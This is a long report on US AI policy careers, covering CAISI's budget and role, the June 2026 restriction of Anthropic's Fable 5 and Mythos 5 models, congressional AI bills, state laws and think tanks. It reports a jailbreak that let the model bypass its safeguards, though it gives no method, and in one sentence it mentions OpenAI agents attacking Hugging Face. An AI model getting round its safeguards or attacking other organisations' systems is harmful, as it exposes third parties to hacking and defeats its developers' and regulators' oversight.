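Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the total to about $15 million. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI could use more resources. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes him on how hard it is to hire experts who could easily earn more at a company. He suggested bringing them in for "tours of duty".

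No law requires CAISI to exist in its present form or to do its present work. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI's tasks into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount in committee, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer also cites a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a spending ceiling, which was $20 million for CAISI.

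The bill would make CAISI harder for a later administration to abolish and might make people more willing to join, but companies would still be free to ignore its findings. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have talked about moving it from Commerce to the Department of Energy, State or Defense, because Commerce's main task is to promote growth.

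The administration had meanwhile given CAISI a marginal role in its plans. In the June order, the White House told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design the new tests and the early access scheme. They have to consult Commerce, which houses CAISI, but Commerce is not on the list of offices the NSA director consults before deciding which models count as covered. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, writes that some officials had pushed for this arrangement to keep national security questions with the traditional security agencies.

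Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, though it could still brief officials in private. An office without legal authority has few ways to get anyone to listen, and publishing is one of the best. If CAISI had found that a popular model was unsafe, customers, reporters and members of Congress could have read the report and asked the company about it. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

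### Who decided to restrict Mythos and Fable

The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The episode is the best available evidence of which jobs matter in urgent government decisions about frontier models, though most accounts rely on unnamed officials and people close to the companies.

Relations were already bad. Anthropic had been giving selected organisations access to an earlier Mythos model to find and fix holes in their software. The government approved a list of 111, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. CAISI seems to have tested Fable, and CEPA, a think tank, writes that the American and British governments reviewed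 the model before its release on 9 June.

Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to bypass its safeguards. The officials suggested he tell Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

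The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Someone close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks gave a different emphasis, saying that Amodei had refused to act and that the administration used export controls reluctantly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m., and Anthropic had switched the models off by 10 p.m.

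Transformer repeats *Politico*'s list of the officials who gave input at the start: Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross, Kessler and three White House aides. None of them worked at CAISI. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings the following Monday, when the models had been offline for more than two days. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

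Kessler gave a somewhat different account, telling Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. A US official likewise told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the problem became apparent (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Both may be right, but officials had only about a day between Jassy's call and the letter, and Kessler confirmed that there was no formal review by other departments. If a CAISI evaluation was decisive, nobody has published it.

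A lawyer who knew the export regulations could have been very useful to either side that day, as long as somebody with access asked for advice. The letter relied on a clause of the 2018 export-control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the two provisions novel. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

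Technical expertise mattered more in the reversal. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA said the first fixes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in more than 99% of cases a new filter blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also refuses more harmless requests. Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

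Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion is hard to reconcile with the official's. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". It also reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and write the same demonstration attack, which suggests the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. Perhaps CAISI thought the original safeguards were strong but still wanted this gap closed. A public report could have settled the question, but CAISI was no longer allowed to publish one.

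Politics also influenced the reversal. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and Baasch pushed for terms industry would like. On 19 June, while the controls were still in force, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The technical staff seem to have had more influence over what Anthropic had to change, and perhaps how long it took, than over whether the models would return.

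Whether the government acted depended on who had access, and nobody could have planned a career around Amazon's boss calling the Treasury. But the people with access soon needed others who understood the models, and there weren't many of them. A technical expert in CAISI or the NSA in June had a real chance to affect the conditions for a major release, even though the first decision had been made without them.

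### Where influence moved after June

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share software flaws that AI has found and coordinate repairs. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) names the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as the agencies running it. The program creates influential work for people who know cybersecurity, especially at the Treasury, which few AI career guides would have recommended a year earlier. There may be few jobs, however, because the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the program in the 2027 budget.

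In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Staff who brief these officials now have access they would not have had in the spring.

The administration has left much of the checking to companies. In September the leading developers signed a voluntary safety pact with Trump. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from early December, says the developers have promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee to oversee the teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027. If the companies keep these promises, some of the people who test frontier models most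 closely will work for private auditors rather than for CAISI.

CAISI moved closer to the president. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

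Critics fear that the White House will tone down or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. The administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China, which makes it inconvenient to find that a leading American model is dangerous. An official who reports directly to the president's advisers may find it harder to deliver such a result than one who works in a standards agency.

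Others think the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where AI decisions were being made. The events of June support this, since CAISI had experts who understood the models, but the people deciding what to do about Fable mostly talked to others.

The worry about independence is reasonable, but CAISI already had little. Its reports stopped and its director lost his job while it was still entirely under Commerce. Better access could therefore be a net gain if Kratsios and Cairncross want to hear bad news and pass it on. The arrangement is informal, so CAISI has no right to insist on either, and the access could end as soon as one of them leaves. Candidates for jobs there can ask who reads the test results and whether a finding has ever changed a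 release. In early November CAISI still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing.

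## Jobs in Congress and the states

Congress could solve most of CAISI's problems by passing a law that made the centre permanent, required companies to let it test their models and protected its right to publish. So far it has done none of this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, as saying in September 2026, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet." But there are many bills, and aides get several chances to change each one before members vote on it.

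### From an idea to a law

The FRONTIER Act is a useful bill to follow because its text has changed so much in public. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two members released on 4 June.

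Members of Congress often don't specify which problem an AI bill should address. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing more. An aide in that position can steer the member towards a bill on loss of control of AI or one on chatbots for children.

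Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. According to the business news site PYMNTS, it would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department, in some cases within seven days. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Irwin (2026) writes in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no other bill would have forced the company to disclose the attack.

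Drafting gives an aide the most room to change what a law would do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, compares the June draft with the July bill. The deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours. The bill also gained a public register of frontier developers and an annual check on whether AI auditors stay independent of the companies they audit. Three of its four definitions of a "critical safety incident" don't require any harm to have happened. These definitions may be broad enough to cover the Hugging Face attack, in which case Irwin's claim about Moran's bill is too strong.

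Seemingly minor drafting choices can determine who is allowed to check frontier models. Several bills rely on licensed private organisations to do this, so the text has to say who can get a licence. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, reports hearing about draft conditions that could exclude METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. One would require evaluators to be for-profit, and another would bar them from taking money from funders with links to AI companies. An aide who knew how few organisations can do this work would notice the problem immediately. The conditions come from one person's account of private conversations and may never appear in a bill.

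How a bill is packaged also matters. As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up. The sponsors instead split it by subject. The Science Committee approved its part over the summer, while the FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection.

Aides also look for cosponsors, mostly by contacting their counterparts in other offices. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed the FRONTIER Act from the start, and it had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Moran's bill had no cosponsors in July, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Cosponsors can't make a committee act, but they show its chair that a bill has support, preferably in both parties.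 Finding cosponsors for AI bills should get easier, because in November a group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, including Moran as one of three co-chairs, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing or a vote. If it does, members can amend it at a session called a markup. In June the House Armed Services Committee considered about 70 amendments to the annual defence bill in 14 hours, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Most passed or failed along party lines. The committee had at most about 12 minutes for each, so members depend heavily on what their aides have told them beforehand.

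Aides on the right subcommittee can also get a proposal into the defence bill itself, a route through the House that Moran's office did not have. The version that came out of that markup included a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department. The programme is much narrower than Moran's bill, since it covers only the department's own systems, but the full House passed it on 22 July, less than a month after Moran introduced his bill.

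In November, members of both parties tried to add chip export controls to the same bill. Lau and colleagues write that one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding some kind of restrictions. Even a must-pass bill can get stuck. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of starting debate on the defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed to end a delay. Once both chambers have a version, negotiators agree on a single text and can drop an added provision without a public vote.

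Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. Instead, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill on 19 November, and by 4 December Obernolte had not signed on to it. Bills that haven't become law lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members of the new Congress can reintroduce the same text, but committee approvals and cosponsors don't carry over.

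### Choosing between congressional jobs

Personal aides get much of their technical knowledge from committee aides, who write briefings that personal aides adapt to their member's priorities. 80,000 Hours considers committee jobs more influential on AI policy and harder to get. It says people commonly start in the personal office of a member who is active on AI, build experience and contacts, and then move to a committee.

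The committees that write AI rules are obvious places to work, but 80,000 Hours thinks people underrate the Appropriations Committees, which control agency budgets. For example, the June draft included $300 million for CAISI over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even if Congress had passed the draft, CAISI would normally have needed the appropriators to provide the money.

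Senators represent whole states and have larger offices than House members, so their aides can usually specialise more. In the smaller House offices, a junior aide may get a large portfolio quickly. The bigger difference is that the minority party has more power in the Senate. The House majority can pass a bill without any minority votes, but Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill while in the minority. An aide to a minority senator therefore has more to bargain with than an aide to a minority House member, who has to rely mostly on persuasion.

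The majority party sets the committees' agendas and hires most of their staff. 80,000 Hours recommends working for the majority to have more impact, but thinks a minority job can still be good preparation, since the next election may change which party is in the majority. Almost all these jobs are partisan, so people can't simply move to whichever party has just won.

Working conditions are worse than in most jobs open to people with technical skills. 80,000 Hours warns of long hours, low job security and high turnover, which fits the short average stay in Kao and Ji's data. In 2022 the House set a minimum salary of $45,000 for its staff. AI companies pay several times that and offer shares.

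### Congress's shortage of expertise

In October 2026, Irwin could find no House member who employed anyone to work only on AI. Moran was about to become the first to do so, and advertised for a fellow with a background in AI, policy research or national security to join his personal staff for the new Congress, alongside the aide who already covered AI.

Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills, which limits what the fellow can do at a markup. But it also means he has no committee experts on AI legislation to ask, which is why he needs a fellow. The fellow can still draft bills and recruit Republican cosponsors. Hammond says technical talent is scarcest on the right, so the person Moran hires may be harder to replace than an equally good aide to a Democrat.

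Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government. The office produced about 750 reports. Committee leaders requested them, and a board of a dozen members, balanced between the parties, approved them. Some answers were quick, but full studies could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

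The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does part of this work. Its science and technology team, set up in 2019, has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Kosar and Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, proposed in 2018 that Congress rebuild a version of the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress could also enlarge the Government Accountability Office's team, pay for more committee experts, or create an office of specialists in regulation. None of these would cost much by federal standards. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, and Graves thinks a new one would need closer to $100 million. According to Transformer, Meta, Google, Anthropic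 and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on lobbying last year, slightly more than the old office's inflation-adjusted budget.

Congress can fund such an office at any time. Kosar argues that it hasn't because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to campaign for more, even when they know what they lack. Fellows paid by outside funders fill some of the gap, which makes the problem less urgent for members but leaves them dependent on those funders.

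A new office may not have changed any AI law. The number of reports is weak evidence of whether members acted on them, and a study that takes a year could be out of date before a committee reads it. There is a stronger case for people who can answer an aide's question the same afternoon. Aides are now most likely to get help that quickly from someone who works for a company with a stake in the answer.

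### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Democrats take control on 3 January. Since the majority hires most committee staff, they will choose most of the few AI specialists Congress has.

No committee chair is official until then, but the likely chairs are known. Frank Pallone is in line to lead House Energy and Commerce, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). That committee received both the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill. Zoe Lofgren has announced that she will seek to chair the House Science Committee, which oversees the agency that houses CAISI. In the Senate, The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists Maria Cantwell as the expected chair of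 Commerce and Sheldon Whitehouse of Judiciary. Elizabeth Warren will probably chair the Banking Committee, which questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips in December.

National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that members usually keep their committee seats when control changes, and that many decisions about membership and leadership happen informally in the ten weeks after the election. Someone who waits until January to contact the new chairs' offices may be late. Members disagree about whether to create special committees on AI, which would hire their own staff. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against the idea to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

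The new staff will inherit a large pile of proposals:

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Require incident reports and independent audits, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Require federal approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Put government evaluators inside companies, set binding standards and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
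| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (R) | Require reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

The first three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, mainly because it would let CAISI restrict AI systems' role in developing their successors. Its emergency powers to halt a model would apply sooner, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. An aide who could shorten that delay might do more good than one who added another requirement.

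Democrats can't pass any of these alone. They need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and if President Trump vetoes a bill, they need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House to override him. A Republican aide who can find some of those votes may matter more in 2027 than another Democratic aide on a committee where everyone already agrees. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Democrats still had no clear consensus on which core ideas should go into a final bill.

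### Working for a state

States have passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has only discussed them. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a technology trade group cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Still, an aide in a state capital has a much better chance than one in Congress of seeing a bill become law within a year or two, and 80,000 Hours says state jobs are less competitive than federal ones.

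A state law can also affect a company's behaviour everywhere, because a safety plan published for California is public in every other state. Other legislatures copy the text. Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act and the FRONTIER Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's.

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It creates an oversight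 office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general enforces the law.

Both laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do. They followed a fight over SB 1047, a more demanding California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. A company may therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

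The definitions leave gaps too. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, while the June federal draft did not. If a model helped with a hundred small attacks, the federal definition might cover the total damage, but the state definitions would not. State officials can't fix such a gap themselves, but they are well placed to notice it and tell the legislature.

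80,000 Hours recommends looking at legislatures, governors' offices and the agencies that carry out AI laws, especially in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. California's Department of Technology took on an AI policy fellow for 2026–27 to advise on frontier AI safety and help write reports for the legislature. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Fellow, California Department of Technology* lists a salary of $90,000 to $110,000. The fellow could work remotely within California. The job required permission to work in the United States but not citizenship, which most federal jobs require.

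State work can also lead to federal work. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, won a seat in the US House in November and wants federal rules on catastrophic risk. More state jobs may open in January, because Democrats took six governorships from Republicans and won the attorney general's office in five more states.

### How pre-emption could cancel state work

Pre-emption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A president can't pre-empt state laws by executive order alone.

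The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Such pressure can work even if it would fail in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

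Utah's AI Transparency Act passed a House committee without opposition. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

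Congress is debating how far a federal AI law should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft was narrower. For three years, it would have let states regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it, which would have suspended much of the work on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a December debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

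The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from putting new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state frontier laws. No state could have demanded more in these areas than the federal law did. Trahan's November rewrite would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would also leave stronger state laws in place.

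A federal floor is much safer for someone planning a state career, but it leaves open how to decide which law is stronger. Suppose a federal law requires reports within 72 hours for a short list of incidents, and a state law allows 15 days but covers many more kinds of incidents. Each is stronger in one respect. Unless Congress writes a test into the statute, judges will have to decide which law is stronger overall, and state officials may not know for years which of their rules they can enforce.

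## Think tanks and advocacy groups: influence without authority

Members of Congress, state legislators and White House officials all get help from people outside government. Some work for companies, and others work for think tanks or for advocacy organisations, which campaign or lobby for particular policies. None of them can make rules, so they have to persuade the people in government who can.

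### How an outside idea gets into a decision

Influence usually starts with a decision that somebody in government already has to make, such as how to word a bill before a markup. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), estimated that the average congressional aide had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. An aide that busy won't read a long report, but might read a two-page memo that arrives the day before the boss needs an opinion. It helps if the aide already knows and trusts the sender. 80,000 Hours thinks the most effective think tanks build this trust first, so they can reach the right person at the right moment.

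An aide who likes the idea then needs legislative text. An outside group can draft a clause or suggest edits to a bill that the aide shares in confidence. CAIP reported that three congressional offices accepted its edits, though none of the three bills became law. One edit would have given a safety office more power, and another would have protected the financial independence of safety officials.

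The member also needs to defend the bill in public. Experts help by testifying at hearings, and advocacy groups help by endorsing the bill, which shows other offices that it has support.

Researchers also bring their ideas into government when they take jobs there. New administrations fill many political jobs from friendly think tanks, and a senior researcher who gets one sometimes takes junior colleagues along.

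### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the government, played a well-documented part in President Biden's executive order on AI. On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's centre on technology and security, testified to a Senate subcommittee and made six recommendations. Biden signed the order about six weeks later. Its fourth section required companies developing very powerful models to report on their training and the results of safety tests.

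Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who opposed the order, later wrote to RAND demanding an explanation. His letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), claims the order contains all six of Alstott's recommendations. It also cites a *Politico* report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesperson as saying that RAND exists to do research and share it.

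Cruz had a reason to exaggerate RAND's role and RAND had a reason to play it down, but they agree that RAND gave the White House material for the order before Biden signed it. RAND therefore probably influenced the text. It is much less clear that the testimony did. RAND may already have been helping with the order when Alstott testified, in which case the testimony and the order match because the same people worked on both.

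Nobody knows what the order would have contained without RAND. Some White House officials already had similar views, partly because they came from the same institutions. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and then worked in the Biden White House until June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

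Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on chip exports to China. He says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and the Washington Examiner accepts that his ties to CSET don't prove that the think tank or its donors dictated his views. His case is good evidence that a think-tank researcher can gain authority by moving into government, but it only weakly supports the claim that CSET's papers caused the chip controls, since he might have reached the same views and the same job from another university post.

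RAND's success didn't last long. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it.

### The Chip Security Act

Credit is harder to assign when many groups want the same thing. The Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced chips to add technical measures against smuggling, such as a way to check which country a chip is in. By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December.

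On 25 March, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group focused on national security, urged members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to vote for the bill the next day. The committee approved it by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted, so nobody can check whether the appeal changed any votes.

There are other explanations for the bill's progress. A week before the vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that this gave the bill new urgency. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, one of the bill's leading supporters credits the Trump administration's technical help and feedback from industry, and links the bill to Trump's AI Action Plan.

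In October CSET published a study of how well such location checks would work. Tavenner (2026) discusses it with one of its three authors in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The study appeared too late to have inspired the bill. But if the bill passes, Commerce Department officials will have to decide what to demand of chipmakers, and the study's findings on what the checks can and cannot do could be very useful to them.

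Companies also use outside influence to stop bills. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the Gain AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Opponents of a bill have an advantage because they can stop it by winning at any one stage.

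### What a charity is allowed to do

CSET's study of chip tracking is research. Someone who uses it to persuade officials that smuggling deserves more attention is doing advocacy. FDD Action was lobbying when it asked legislators to vote for a particular bill.

Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The code limits how much charities can lobby. The federal tax agency's regulations (IRS, 2020) distinguish direct lobbying (giving legislators or their aides a view on specific legislation) from grassroots lobbying (urging the public to contact them).

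A charity can still publish a paper that favours a bill. *Limitations on Lobbying Activities* (2000), a guide by the law firm Venable, explains that nonpartisan research doesn't count as lobbying if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The exception doesn't cover a paper that the charity sends only to people on one side of the issue, or one that directly tells the public to act.

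Charities can also do some open lobbying. Most can choose to have it judged by how much they spend, and the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the limits on a sliding scale. A charity that spends $5 million a year on its mission can spend up to $400,000 of that on lobbying. The limit reaches its maximum of $1 million when a charity spends $17 million a year, so a very large think tank can spend only a small share of its budget on lobbying. A charity that goes over the limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that lobbies too much over four years can lose its tax exemption.

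These limits apply to legislation. Helping the White House write an executive order doesn't count as lobbying under this part of the tax code, so a charity could do what RAND did without using any of its allowance.

A group that mainly wants to lobby needs a legal form other than a charity, usually a 501(c)(4) organisation, which the IRS allows to lobby as its only activity. It can also do some work supporting election candidates, which charities cannot do at all. But donors can't deduct their gifts, and many foundations can't or won't fund such groups. Some organisations therefore run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side. They have to plan this in advance, because a charity that loses its status for lobbying too much can't become a 501(c)(4).

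### The main employers

Ten organisations cover most of the range of jobs for people worried about advanced AI:

| Organisation | Main work on AI | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Long studies, technical security research, testimony | Defence and security officials, the White House |
| CSET | Data-based studies of chips, talent and Chinese AI | Security officials, Congress |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Reports on defence, chips and competition with China | Security officials of both parties |
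| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Reports and memos on frontier AI and national security | Federal officials, congressional aides |
| GovAI | Academic research on how to govern frontier AI | Governments and AI companies in Britain and the US |
| Institute for Law & AI | Legal analysis of proposed rules and existing powers | Legislators, government lawyers |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology policy from the political right | Republican offices and appointees |
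| Federation of American Scientists | Short proposals that an agency could carry out | Agencies, Congress |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lobbying, backed by its own policy research | Congress |
| Encode | Campaigns for particular bills | State legislatures, Congress |

These organisations differ a lot in size. RAND is by far the largest, though most of its staff work on other subjects. GovAI had about 32 full-time research posts in 2025, mostly in Britain. A former CAIP employee said that year that Americans for Responsible Innovation had built the biggest team in AI policy advocacy. The organisation has both a charity and a lobbying arm, and *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* notes that Open Philanthropy gave large grants to both. CAIP would have belonged in the last group of the table, but it closed in 2025.

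An applicant should look at what an organisation's staff do all day as well as at its stated mission. Someone who likes long technical projects could do well at RAND and be miserable at Encode, where much of the work is building coalitions and meeting legislators' aides.

### Junior and senior jobs

A junior analyst mostly reads and writes. Typical tasks include following bills, checking facts for a senior colleague's memo, drafting comments on a proposed rule and organising briefings. Analysts may rarely meet officials. 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit at this stage is usually career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs more influential. Many junior congressional aides started in think tanks.

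A senior policy lead chooses which decisions to try to influence and negotiates with the people making them. Senior staff also testify, talk to reporters and raise money. Open Philanthropy's *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, a job advertisement from October 2025, describes the work as policy, relationship-building and funding. Advisers who concentrated on grants would direct $10 million to $30 million in their first year. The pay offered was about $184,000 for people with roughly five to ten years' experience and $225,000 for those with more than ten, both including a $23,000 retirement contribution. Open Philanthropy is a funder, so these figures aren't a reliable guide to think-tank salaries.

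Even very good people in these jobs often fail. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, said that if the test is getting policy implemented, "most would probably fail most of the time." Even a good proposal can fail because nobody in power wants it at the time.

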